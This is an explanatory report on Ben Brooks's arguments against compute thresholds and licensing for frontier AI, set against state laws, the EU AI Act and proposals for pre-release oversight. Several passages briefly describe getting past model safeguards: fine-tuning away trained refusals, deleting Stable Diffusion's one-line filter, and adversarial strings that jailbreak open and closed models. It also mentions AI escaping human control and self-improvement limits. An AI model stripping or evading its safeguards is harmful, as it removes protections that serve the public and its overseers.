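# Ben Brooks's opposition to compute thresholds and licensing in frontier AI regulation

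## Who Ben Brooks is and which rules he argues against

Ben Brooks is a technology policy specialist who leads public policy at Black Forest Labs, a German company that develops image-generating AI models. Since 2023 he has argued to lawmakers in Washington, London and Brussels against compute thresholds and licensing for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. A compute threshold imposes legal duties on a model or its developer when training uses more than a set amount of computing power. Licensing requires a developer to get official permission before training or releasing a model. Brooks wants the law to address harmful uses and the products that companies build from models. For the models themselves, he thinks governments should ask developers for disclosure at most.

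Before working in AI, Brooks handled regulation for the ride-hailing company Uber, the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase and Google's drone delivery service Wing, in what OpenUK's profile *Ben Brooks* calls "high-stakes or permission-based domains". By July 2023 he was head of public policy at Stability AI, which was then developing the image generator Stable Diffusion. His Senate testimony that month, *Artificial Intelligence and Intellectual Property* (2023), dealt mostly with copyright. But in his written answers a month later, *Response to questions from Senator Tillis* (2023), he already argued that the risk of an AI system depends on how someone deploys it.

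Brooks then became a fellow at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, where he studied how AI legislation directly and indirectly affects the development of open models, according to *Open Source Lawfare* (2025), the center's notice for a talk he gave. He later joined Black Forest Labs, whose team he had known for years. In *Open Models, Measurable Safeguards*, an interview with the venture capital firm a16z, he recalls first contacting them when they were working on Stable Diffusion and a congresswoman had asked the White House for export controls to stop its release.

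Both of his AI employers publish models that anyone can download, so he has a professional interest in defeating rules that would make such releases difficult. Companies that keep their models on their own servers have the opposite interest. In AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), Brooks argues that these companies can satisfy a licensing regime more easily than their open competitors, and he writes that OpenAI and Anthropic lobbied for developer licensing. But a company's commercial position only loosely predicts what it will support. When California debated a frontier AI bill in 2024, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it and Anthropic gave it measured support, according to Kohler's *All Eyes on Sacramento* (2024).

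### Open-weight and closed models

A trained model consists of a very large set of numbers, called parameters or "weights", and the code that runs them. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and modify the model. If a model is closed, its developer keeps the weights private, and customers can only use it by sending requests over the internet.

The two differ most visibly in modification. Someone who has the weights can fine-tune the model, or train it further on new examples, at a small fraction of the original cost. Most people do this to make the model better at their own task. By Brooks's count in AI Frontiers, developers had shared over 140,000 derivatives of Meta's Llama models and 160,000 of Alibaba's Qwen by August 2025. He concedes there that fine-tuning can also remove a model's trained refusals of dangerous requests, "sometimes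 with trivial ease".

A closed-model company can also monitor how customers use its model, because every request passes through its servers. It can filter prompts and answers, look for patterns of abuse and suspend accounts. The developer of an open-weight model cannot see requests that users run on their own hardware. This privacy attracts many users, since it lets a hospital or a bank work with confidential records without sending them to an outside supplier.

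Open-weight models are also harder to recall than closed ones. If a closed model turns out to have a dangerous capability, the company can patch it or switch it off for everyone. The developer of an open-weight model can delete the files from Hugging Face, the main public repository for such models, but this doesn't remove the copies people have already made.

Brooks himself names all three differences in his interview with a16z. They matter because a legal duty that looks neutral can be easy for one kind of developer and impossible for the other. For example, a closed-model company can obey a shutdown order within minutes, but the publisher of an open-weight model cannot shut down copies on other people's machines.

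### Measuring training compute

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. (Here the term is a quantity. It is easy to confuse with operations per second, which is a measure of a chip's speed.) For a language model there is a simple estimate:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

A token is a word or a piece of a word. The six is the approximate number of arithmetic operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Processing the token takes roughly two, one multiplication and one addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more. In models that switch on only part of the network for each token, only the active parameters count.

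Take Llama 3.1, which Meta released as an open-weight model in 2024. Its largest version has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens:

6 × (4.05 × 10^11) × (1.56 × 10^13) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs

That is nearly four times the 10^25 threshold in the European Union's AI Act, but well under half of the 10^26 that American lawmakers have generally used. Meta could have trained the same network on about 41 trillion tokens before reaching the American threshold. So the same open-weight model, with the same capabilities, is subject to special duties in Europe but not to the corresponding American rules.

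Brooks's employers have worked at a much smaller scale. Stability AI (2024), in *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, said its image models had between 800 million and 8 billion parameters, at most a fiftieth of the size of Llama 3.1. Thresholds at these levels would probably never have applied to them. The submission, which lists Brooks as its contact, focuses more on the supply of open models in general and on what a threshold might later become.

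### Reporting, disclosure, liability and licensing

The proposals of the past few years impose at least four kinds of duty, which differ a good deal in how much they constrain a developer. People on both sides of this debate tend to group them together as "regulating frontier models."

The lightest kind of rule is a reporting requirement, which makes developers tell the government certain facts. The standard example is President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023. It required companies to notify the federal government when they trained a model using more than 10^26 operations, and to hand over the results of their safety tests. A lower threshold of 10^23 operations applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. The order gave officials information but no general power to stop a release. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

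Disclosure rules require more of developers, who must document the model and its risks for a regulator, customers or the public. The EU AI Act imposes such duties for all general-purpose models and has a stricter tier for those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs in the stricter tier once its training compute passes 10^25 FLOPs, although the developer can contest this and the European Commission can add models below the threshold. Developers in this tier must notify the Commission, test their models, report serious incidents and reduce the risks they find, which goes somewhat beyond disclosure. These rules have applied since August 2025. The Act's partial exemption for open-source developers does not cover this tier, which is one reason Brooks pays it so much attention. Developers can still release a model without waiting for the Commission's approval.

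Under a liability rule, the state leaves the decision to the developer and holds it responsible for the consequences. California's SB 1047 was the most prominent attempt at such a rule. It covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and exceeded a compute threshold taken from the Biden order, as well as versions of those models that cost more than $10 million to fine-tune. Developers would have had to take "reasonable care" to avoid causing or enabling critical harms, such as mass casualties or cyberattacks on infrastructure, and the state's attorney general could have sued those who didn't. Kohler lists other duties, including annual audits and the ability to shut a model down completely. After open-source developers complained, legislators limited the shutdown duty to models under the developer's control. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it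 in September 2024.

Licensing is the only one of the four under which a developer must wait for a yes. In September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which developers of sophisticated general-purpose models would have needed a licence from an independent oversight body. They described the trigger by capability, with GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, as the example, and gave no compute figure. Congress has not enacted it. (These licences have nothing to do with the copyright licences that developers attach to open-weight models, which set out what users may do with them. Stability AI used the latter routinely.)

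A compute threshold determines which models a rule covers, while a licence is one requirement the rule might impose. The Biden order set a compute threshold but did not require licences, and the Blumenthal-Hawley framework proposed licences with no compute threshold. Gladstone AI, a consultancy, combined the two approaches in its 2024 plan. According to Stability AI's summary, the plan would have required licences for models that scored 70 percent or more on a common multiple-choice test and banned training above 10^25 FLOPs. Stability AI estimated that the test score alone would have brought at least 250 open models under the plan. India briefly required companies to get "explicit permission" from the government before making certain AI models available to users, with no compute test, and then amended the rule.

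An argument against one of these is therefore not automatically an argument against the other, but Brooks's side has not always distinguished them. The Stability AI submission refers to efforts "to develop a licensing regime" and cites SB 1047 in a footnote, which describes the bill as a set of reporting requirements. The submission does give a reason for treating the two together, which is that open-source developers feared the reporting thresholds in the Biden order would later become the basis for pre-release controls. On that view, even a light duty is suspect if it sets a threshold that a licensing regime could use. Brooks also objects to export controls on model weights and to rules that would make developers liable for what others do with modified copies of their models.

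### What is law in December 2026

Three American states have enacted laws on frontier models. Each law uses a compute threshold, plus a revenue test that limits the heavier duties to large companies.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027 (audits from 2028) |
| Compute trigger for a "frontier model" | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations |
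| Revenue trigger for a "large frontier developer" | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year | More than $500 million a year |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Filing and fee to operate | No | Yes, with renewal every two years | Yes |

The California and New York statutes have nearly identical definitions. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* both count operations used in fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as in the original training run, so the estimate above is somewhat lower than the legal figure. A "frontier developer" must itself have used, or intend to use, that much compute. On a plain reading, a small firm that downloads and adjusts someone else's frontier model is not covered.

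Any developer over the compute threshold must publish a short report covering topics such as a model's intended uses when it releases the model. It must also notify the state of critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. Only developers that also meet the revenue test must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Both legislatures define catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident involving weapons of mass destruction, certain crimes committed without meaningful human oversight, or escape from human control. They exclude risks from information that a model provides if a person could find it in similar form in a public source other than a foundation model.

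New York also originally used compute to decide who counted as a large developer. Its legislature switched to revenue in an amendment that also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. California's compute threshold may also change. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the law's definitions, considering, among other factors, whether developers can tell before training that the law will apply to them.

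Illinois went furthest with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that it is the only one of the three laws to require independent audits of large developers. The auditor checks whether a company complies with the law, but the company does not need a clean audit before it releases a model.

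The registration requirement in New York's law comes closest to a licence in its wording. A large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. It is registration rather than licensing because the statement consists of names, addresses, owners and contact details, the text doesn't provide for officials to assess the model or approve the filing, and the penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day plus any fees owed. The Daily Herald reported that Illinois legislators added a similar filing and fee by amendment.

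President Trump signed an executive order on June 2, 2026 that invites developers to give the government access to their most capable models before release. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly states that it is not intended to create mandatory licensing or preclearance (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026). Officials are to decide which models it covers through classified tests of their ability to carry out cyber operations (JURIST, *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, 2026), and participating developers would provide access 30 days before a public release.

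## Brooks's case and the rules he would prefer

The fullest version of Brooks's case is *Comments on Dual Use Foundation AI Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, which Stability AI sent to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) in March 2024. The NTIA, a US Commerce Department agency, was gathering views on open-weight models. The positions are the company's, but Brooks has since argued for many of them under his own name.

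### Compute as a proxy for risk

Stability AI called compute thresholds "coarse proxies for risk". A regulator who knows that a model took 10^26 operations to train can tell roughly how large it is, but not what it can do or whether existing defences would stop someone from doing harm with it. The company complained that officials had no framework for working this out, even for models above the threshold.

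Stability AI also disputed one of the reasons for having thresholds. Some supporters of frontier rules argue that large models gain new abilities suddenly and unpredictably, so regulators should watch any model larger than those that already exist. Stability AI cited research that attributes many of these jumps to the way people score the tests. If a test gives credit only for a fully correct five-digit answer, a model that gets each digit right half the time will score about 3 percent, and one that gets each digit right 90 percent of the time will score about 59 percent. The score can therefore jump even when the underlying skill improves steadily. This is a fair response to the claim about sudden abilities, but it does little for the case against thresholds, because training compute is a better guide to abilities if they improve smoothly with scale.

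In his own writing, Brooks puts more weight on growth. He argued in 2024 that the compute and money developers spend on large models multiply every year, so harmless models will soon cross any fixed threshold. Stability AI estimated that the cost of compute halves about every two and a half years, which would bring a $100 million training run down to $25 million in five years. The company also expected developers to distil large models by training small ones to imitate them. A small model could inherit a dangerous ability this way and stay under the threshold. If legislators raise the threshold to exempt the harmless models, they will miss more of the distilled ones.

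Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047, defended the threshold as a filter. Wiener (2024), in *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, pointed out that no publicly released model had then used 10^26 operations, and that testers had already checked the existing ones for highly hazardous capabilities. On this view, the threshold only has to pick out models that nobody has examined yet, so compute doesn't have to measure risk.

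Legislators often exempt cheap or low-compute models to protect small developers. In 2025 Brooks also argued in AI Frontiers that these exemptions create a "regulatory cliff" for open developers, who have few obligations until their models approach the frontier and then face duties with no clear way to comply. They can avoid the cliff by staying small or keeping their best weights private, but either way the public gets open models that lag behind closed ones. Brooks calls the idea that such models are good enough the "poor cousin theory of open source".

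### Licensing and the freedom to publish

In the United States, people can generally publish software and research without asking permission, and the government has to justify exceptions. Stability AI told the NTIA that licensing would reverse this "presumption of openness". It also expected officials to attach conditions that open developers couldn't meet, because other people keep modifying an open-weight model after release.

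The company cited precedents from export law. American export controls generally don't apply to unclassified technology that is already public. And when an international agreement defined "intrusion software" so broadly that it threatened ordinary security research, the US government renegotiated the text. The government has usually treated software this way, but these are policy choices that a later government could change.

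Stability AI cited the *Bernstein* litigation of the 1990s as a constitutional precedent, which would be harder to get around. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, wanted to publish an encryption program, but the government required an export licence. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that the licensing scheme was a prior restraint, a rule that blocks speech in advance instead of punishing harm afterwards. The judges compared it to making mathematicians get a licence before they publish equations. Stability AI argued that courts would view restrictions on model weights the same way.

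*Bernstein* is weaker support than it looks. The appeals court withdrew its opinion to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its encryption rules before the judges could rule again. The withdrawn opinion also relied on the fact that programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to each other, which nobody does with billions of weights. Brooks was more careful about this history than his former employer. On a Lawfare podcast, Frazier, Brooks and Patja's *Ben Brooks on the Rise of Open Source AI* (2025), he described much of the litigation as unresolved.

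Stability AI used Gladstone AI's plan to show how far licensing could reach. The plan used MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects. GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, had already scored about 70 percent, roughly the level that would have required a licence. Anyone who released such a model without one would have faced expedited criminal proceedings. Because the trigger was a test score rather than an amount of compute, the example also shows that regulators can't fix a coarse threshold just by switching from size to capability. They also have to choose a test that tracks danger and a score that will still make sense in a year.

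Brooks also made a strategic argument. In *US leadership in AI requires open-source diplomacy*, published in The Hill in January 2025, he and Michelle Fang, who worked at the AI computing firm Cerebras, warned that licensing or export controls would leave "a vacuum for Chinese AI labs to fill". Businesses abroad want models they can modify and run privately. If American companies stop supplying them, Brooks and Fang argued, these businesses will build on Chinese models, which by law must follow Communist Party doctrine. They wanted Washington to invest in open models and favour them in government purchasing, to create a lasting dependence on American technology.

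This argument about the downsides of restrictions holds only if a licence would keep American developers from releasing competitive open models. It is much weaker against a rule that requires them to test a model and publish the results.

### SB 1047 and indirect restriction

Brooks worries just as much about laws that never mention open models. A week before California's legislative session ended, he set out this concern in *California's AI Reforms Scare All Developers, Not Just Big Tech* (2024), which he signed as Stability AI's head of public policy. He argued that SB 1047 required commitments that only closed developers could keep, so it would end open frontier releases without banning them. Legislators passed the bill within days, and its text, *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024), supports some of his claims much better than others.

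His weakest example is the shutdown duty. He wrote that users had downloaded Meta's Llama 3 more than eight million times in a month, and that no developer could recall files from that many people. But he acknowledged that he was describing earlier drafts, and that legislators had since limited the duty to models under the developer's control. Wiener had told critics in July that he had always intended this limit.

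Brooks also overstated the duty to attribute an AI system's actions to the underlying model. He compared this duty to asking a paper company to monitor what its customers write. Developers only had to take "reasonable care" to make attribution possible, "to the extent reasonably possible". A developer of open models could have argued that it had no reasonable way to trace copies on other people's computers.

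On modification, Brooks objected to a duty to implement "administrative, technical, and physical" protections. The full clause required reasonable cybersecurity protections appropriate to the model's risks. It covered "derivatives", the bill's term for both unaltered copies and modified versions, only if the developer controlled them, so it was mostly about securing the developer's own systems.

Other clauses had no such limit and support his worry better than the one he quoted. The bill's central duty of reasonable care covered a model and its derivatives, whoever controlled them. If an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm remained, the developer could not release the model. A closed company could reduce that risk by policing its customers, but an open developer could rely only on safeguards it had trained into the model. For some capable models, keeping the weights private might have been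 the only lawful option.

Brooks also claimed that developers would have to guarantee that nobody could use a model to cause $500 million in losses, even after sophisticated criminals had spent $10 million modifying it. The bill did not require such a guarantee. Legislators had already changed its standard from "reasonable assurance" to "reasonable care", according to *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*.

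Only some losses counted towards the $500 million. The damage had to come from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, from a model that did something seriously criminal with limited human oversight, or from some comparably grave harm to public safety. Fraud over a messaging app, one of Brooks's comparisons, would not normally have qualified. But he had some basis for calling the harms cumulative, because the state could add up the damage from a series of cyberattacks.

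Responsibility for a modified model depended partly on the $10 million figure. Anyone who spent more than that on fine-tuning and used at least 3 × 10^25 operations became the developer of a new covered model. Brooks was right that the original developer could remain responsible for smaller changes, although the drafting is odd. Read literally, the definition of a derivative included fine-tuned copies only if the fine-tuning cost *more* than $10 million. That would leave out the cheap fine-tuning that removes a model's refusals. But developers had to explain how their tests assessed the risks of "post-training modifications", a term that expressly included removing safeguards, so they could hardly have ignored such fine-tuning.

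In my reading, his best argument is about vagueness. The attorney general would decide whom to sue, and a jury would decide what "reasonable" meant. For a model trained with $100 million of compute, the civil penalty for a first violation could be up to $10 million. Among other factors, the court would consider how a developer's safety protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models. Most of those developers keep their models closed, so an open developer might have been judged against practices it couldn't adopt. A year later, Brooks made the same complaint about frontier rules in general.

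Wiener replied that SB 1047 added little to the liability developers already faced, since anyone injured by a model can sue under ordinary tort law. He also wrote that the attorney general could sue only after a catastrophe. The text that passed later that summer was broader, allowing court orders to stop a violation and penalties for an imminent threat to public safety. Some people who wanted to protect open models still sided with him. The Substack essay *SB 1047: AI Safety Regulation Gets Real, Part II* defended the bill, arguing that developers would owe only the care expected of a normal organisation in their position.

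On another Lawfare podcast, Frazier, Wiener and Patja's *State Senator Scott Wiener on His Controversial AI Bill, SB 1047* (2024), Wiener also said that regulating models and regulating uses "are not mutually exclusive". He complained that critics who told him to regulate applications were also opposing bills that did so. That complaint doesn't fit Brooks very well, because Brooks has consistently asked for new laws against particular kinds of misuse.

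### Safeguards outside the model

Brooks wants many people and companies to share the work of preventing harm. In late 2023, he described four lines of defence in his *Statement to the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*. Developers remove unsafe material from the training data and train the model to behave better. Deployers filter prompts and outputs. Users are subject to the laws on fraud, hacking and abuse, and other companies use AI to detect misuse. Stability AI's comments to the NTIA assigned much of that detection to social media, search and streaming platforms. By 2025, Brooks had added banks that block suspicious payments and suppliers who control the ingredients for dangerous weapons.

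The first two layers are much weaker once a model's weights are public, and how much protection is left depends on the harm. A social network can remove a deepfake after somebody posts it. Protection against a biological weapon depends heavily on the company that sells the materials.

Brooks accepts that some safeguards belong in the model. Black Forest Labs tested its FLUX.2 image models for their tendency to produce sexual deepfakes and child sexual abuse material. By its own account, they had less than a tenth as many vulnerabilities as other leading open-weight image models, and safeguards added after the main training run cut vulnerabilities by up to 98 percent. Such images are illegal or abusive in almost any context, but Brooks told a16z that many other risks depend on context, so a developer can't remove them without also removing legitimate uses.

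His main request of government is a systematic review of where existing law falls short. His favourite example is intimate imagery shared without consent. Stability AI pointed out in 2024 that federal law had no criminal penalty for distributing it, and Congress introduced one the following year. He also likes to cite the British government, which asked its regulators whether they had the powers and resources to deal with AI in their own fields. By his account, all but one of the 12 or 13 said yes. Their answers are useful for fields such as medicine or finance, but a regulator's confidence about its own field doesn't settle who should deal with a general-purpose model that belongs to none of them.

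He also wants public funding for research on evaluation. Stability AI asked the US AI Safety Institute, then the government's main body for testing AI, to study both how models behave when first released and how well they withstand malicious fine-tuning. In 2025 Brooks argued that the government needs this kind of monitoring because officials who can't see risks coming tend to overreact to the latest release.

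He doesn't rule out restrictions altogether. His 2023 statement included a three-step test for policymakers, which Stability AI expanded to four steps in its comments to the NTIA:

1. Assess the initial risk that someone will misuse the model catastrophically, given what it can realistically do.
2. Measure how far technical and legal safeguards across the whole supply chain reduce that risk.
3. Decide whether the remaining risk justifies further intervention. The company suggested looking at marginal risk here, meaning the risk beyond what existing technology already makes possible.
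4. Weigh the cost of restriction, including the loss of transparency, competition and security.

The third step is the hard one, and Stability AI admitted that it had no bright line to offer. Brooks later argued in AI Frontiers that regulators should consider how confident they are in an estimate of harm, as well as the harm's probability and size, and should leave powerful open models legal until the evidence is good enough. His opponents can reply that waiting is riskier for open models than for closed ones, since he agrees that developers may be unable to withdraw open models. The first step also complicates his preference for rules on use, because somebody has to find out what a model can do, and for an open-weight model the useful time to do this is before release.

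Stability AI came close to accepting a model-level rule only for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It wrote that a single theft or misuse could be unacceptable with these risks, so regulators might focus on any weights without heightened security, including those of closed models that companies use only internally.

### What Brooks now accepts

Brooks has become more willing to regulate developers directly. In 2023 he urged senators to be cautious about mandatory disclosure, notification and audits as well as licensing, because all of them would burden people who share open models the most. The next year Stability AI was still worried about what the reporting thresholds in President Biden's executive order might lead to. By May 2025 Brooks was placing that order's reporting duty at the "less problematic end of the spectrum". He noted that the government hadn't even told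 developers which tests to run.

Brooks went further in August 2025, writing in AI Frontiers that "if necessary" governments could require frontier developers to get third-party evaluations before release, share the findings with government institutes and document why they decided to release the model. He described these obligations as relatively straightforward and saw few good public-interest objections to them. The developer would still make the final decision on release. California's SB 53, enacted later, doesn't require an independent audit, so Brooks was prepared to accept more on outside testing than the state went on to require.

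In his 2026 interview with a16z, Brooks said that the move from SB 1047 to SB 53 was "the right direction", though he endorsed neither bill. He approved of targeted rules on disclosing risk assessments and evaluations, but still opposed rules that define how much risk is acceptable, because they favour closed developers. His most consistent position has been to accept a duty to test and report, but not a standard that could stop an open release, except as a last resort.

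Any duty on "frontier developers" needs a trigger, however, and Brooks hasn't proposed one. A revenue test would exempt small companies like his own, whatever their models could do. A capability test would be circular if the duty is to evaluate the model, because the developer would have to evaluate it to find out whether the duty applied. Training compute is a crude measure, but a developer can estimate it before training begins. His objections to it are strongest when crossing the threshold could block a release. If crossing it only requires an outside test and a report, the developer of a harmless model loses some time and money, which can hurt a small company, but it can still publish the weights.

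## The case for overseeing frontier models before release

In July 2023, *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart et al., 2023) made a detailed case for acting before a frontier model reaches the public, arguing that three problems set these models apart from other software: dangerous capabilities can appear unexpectedly, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a deployed model, and capabilities spread quickly. The 24 researchers who signed the paper included staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft as well as academics and policy analysts, and signing did not commit them to every claim in it.

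Their worry about unexpected capabilities rested partly on the sudden jumps in test scores that Stability AI later disputed. It also rested on the fact that people keep finding new abilities in models already in use, which better scoring wouldn't fix. For example, users got much better answers from language models by telling them to reason step by step. Connecting a model to a search engine or a calculator can have a similar effect. A developer can therefore test a model honestly, release it, and only later learn what it can do.

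On misuse, the group conceded a good deal to Brooks's side. They wrote that the harm in a model's output may depend almost entirely on context the developer can't see, since the same ability can be used to write a company newsletter or propaganda. They still wanted safeguards in the model, but noted that users kept finding prompts to get around them.

Capabilities spread because a model costs far more to train than to run, so many more people can misuse a frontier model than can build one. Capabilities can also spread without open release. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within a week people had posted them publicly. Competitors also tend to reproduce a new result within a year or two, and thieves can take a model before its developer releases it.

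### From safety standards to licences

Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to help write safety standards, to collect information through disclosure, audits and whistleblower protection, and to make sure that companies comply. Under their proposed standards, a risk assessment would determine how a developer could release a model:

- If severe harm is very unlikely, even after later improvements to the model, frontier rules add no restrictions.
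- If the assessment is inconclusive, the developer keeps the weights from high-risk parties and watches for new dangers for perhaps 12 months.
- If the model has both safe and severely dangerous uses, the developer releases it behind safeguards such as identity checks and limits on fine-tuning.
- If the developer can't confidently reduce a severe risk, it doesn't release the model.

Only a model in the lowest category could go straight to open release. An inconclusive result could delay an open developer by a year, and by then a better model would probably have surpassed its own. The group also wanted developers to be able to withdraw a deployed model quickly, and suggested delaying open release until it appears safe enough.

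They were more tentative about licensing. They thought self-regulation would not be enough, and described two stronger options: an authority that penalises companies for breaking the standards, and a licence that companies need in advance. They considered licences justified only for the riskiest activities, where evidence suggests large-scale harm is possible and other approaches look inadequate. They warned that licensing could be an excessive burden for the models of 2023.

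A licence to deploy would resemble drug approval. The group thought governments might also need to license development, because companies use models internally and thieves can steal them before release. American law already has similar rules for experimental aircraft, which need a special certificate before testing, and for laboratories that hold certain dangerous pathogens.

The scheme depends partly on frontier models staying expensive to train. The group accepted that if millions of people could afford to train them, governments might have to put more effort into regulating use and defending against attacks.

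### Compute as a first filter

In *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024), the fullest defence of these thresholds, Heim and Koessler began by agreeing with Brooks that they measure risk badly. They described a chain of loose correlations in which more compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring more capability, and more capability tends to bring more risk. They called compute "a very crude proxy" for risk.

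Supporters of compute thresholds argue that a regulator can know a model's training compute early and check it cheaply, because a company can estimate the figure before training begins and cloud providers can verify it without seeing the model's design. A company could adjust a model to score lower on a particular test without making it much less capable, but if it cuts compute while using the same methods, it will get a worse model. Compute also costs money, so a high threshold spares most startups and academics. Heim and Koessler put the computing cost of a 10^26-operation training run at about $70 million, and of a 10^25-operation run at about $7 million.

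They concluded that a crude measure should trigger only light duties. A model over the threshold would require notification, testing and a risk assessment, and the results would determine which safeguards it needed. Regulators could require a few precautions from the start, such as protecting the weights from theft, but developers should be able to drop them if the model proves harmless. The European Union treats large online platforms similarly. A platform with 45 million monthly users in the EU has to assess its risks, whether or not it has done any harm.

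This answers Brooks's complaint that compute is a poor measure of danger, as long as the threshold is used only as a filter. It deals less well with his point that any fixed number goes out of date. Heim and Koessler agreed that regulators would have to keep revising the figure. Better algorithms produce the same capability with less compute, which is a reason to lower the threshold, but cheaper chips bring smaller companies over it, which is a reason to raise it. A regulator with the power to amend the threshold could respond to these changes, but might still move it in the wrong direction.

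Distillation is a bigger gap, because the claim that compute thresholds are hard to evade holds only if the training method stays fixed, and distillation changes the method. The EU AI Act's recitals suggest counting the compute used to generate synthetic training data, which should capture at least part of the compute behind a distilled model.

Improvements after the main training run cause a similar difficulty. Heim and Koessler advised regulators to ignore fine-tuning compute, which was usually about 1 percent of the total. But they cited estimates that such improvements could help as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute. They suggested regulators could set the threshold about ten times lower to allow for this, which would cover more harmless models.

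The filter also doesn't remove Stability AI's fear that reporting thresholds would become the basis for controls on release, because regulators under Heim and Koessler's scheme examine a model to decide whether to impose further requirements. The risk to an open developer depends on what the law allows regulators to do after a bad result.

### Why penalties for misuse may not be enough

Brooks would rather punish misuse and strengthen the defences around a model. The usual reply is that punishment comes too late and doesn't reach everyone. A regulator can revoke a hospital's or a bank's licence, but Anderljung and colleagues pointed out that criminals, terrorists and hostile governments are much harder to regulate. Societies generally accept after-the-fact punishment for fraud because courts can compensate victims and the threat of prison deters some offenders, but neither compensation nor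 deterrence helps much if a single attack kills thousands of people.

This is an argument for prevention, though, which can happen outside the model. Brooks wants suppliers to control dangerous materials, and Anderljung and colleagues also asked DNA synthesis companies to screen orders for hazardous sequences. The two sides disagree about whether such barriers are strong enough without controls on the model.

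Open release makes the problem of timing worse because a developer can't undo it, as Seger, Dreksler and colleagues stressed in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). Stable Diffusion's safety filter, one of their examples, ran as a separate step after the model, so a user could remove it by deleting one line of code. Developers can train refusals into the weights instead, but users can fine-tune those away. Running the model is also cheap. Seger and colleagues estimated that the largest Llama 2 model cost Meta between $1.7 million and $3.4 million to train, and that a 750-word prompt cost a user at most six cents.

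Supporters of open source often answer that publication helps defenders find and fix flaws. Seger and colleagues largely agreed for ordinary software, because programmers can usually write a patch and distribute it easily, but they expected publication to favour attackers more as AI models become more capable. Flaws in a model take longer to fix, the fixes are often partial, and anyone who wants to exploit a flaw will keep the old version. In one case, researchers used open models to find strings of characters that made models obey harmful requests, and the same strings worked on closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. This example supports both sides, because openness also helped the researchers discover the weakness and warn people about it.

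Seger and colleagues did not oppose open models in general. They thought open release had brought large net benefits so far, and that only some highly capable future models should stay closed, at least at first. For those, they suggested three partial substitutes:

- **Staged release**, in which the developer widens access gradually. This costs an open developer time, but can still end with public weights.
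- **Structured access**, in which researchers and auditors study the model through a controlled interface. This preserves some outside scrutiny but is no use to a hospital that wants to run the model on its own machines.
- **Democratic oversight**, in which the public gets more say over how companies develop and govern AI. This spreads control without giving anyone the weights.

They also wanted governments to enforce safety measures when the stakes are high enough, and listed licensing as one option alongside liability, fines and other penalties.

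### Amodei's plan and the power to block a model

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026 that the evidence now justifies stronger rules. Anthropic had supported transparency laws the year before, he wrote, because the risks were still too unclear to write good binding rules. He said that Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with serious implications for cybersecurity, had changed this. He now wanted governments to treat frontier models as the Federal Aviation Administration treats aircraft, with compulsory testing and the power to block or reverse a release.

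In November, Amodei (2026) went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing five principles for legislation. Stanton (2026) describes them in more detail in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*. Companies would assess the risks whenever they start training a new frontier model or begin using one internally. Government agencies, or private organisations they license, would test the models. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with roughly an employee's access. A "speed limit" would stop AI systems from improving themselves without human involvement, perhaps by requiring a wait before a much more capable model could help build its successors. Anthropic already imposes a 14-day wait on itself. The law would also moderate how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

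The testing principle comes closest to pre-approval. Amodei wants the government to be able to block commercial releases, as well as internal training and deployment, if a model poses an "unacceptable risk to the public". Strictly speaking, this is a veto, because a company could go ahead unless officials stopped it. But if the law also required official testing before release, the company would have to wait to see whether officials objected, and this would differ little from a licence. The risk assessments, embedded evaluators and waiting period don't require anyone's permission, although the waiting period would still restrict what a company can do with its own model. The limit on the industry's pace could become a form of licensing, depending on how legislators enforced it.

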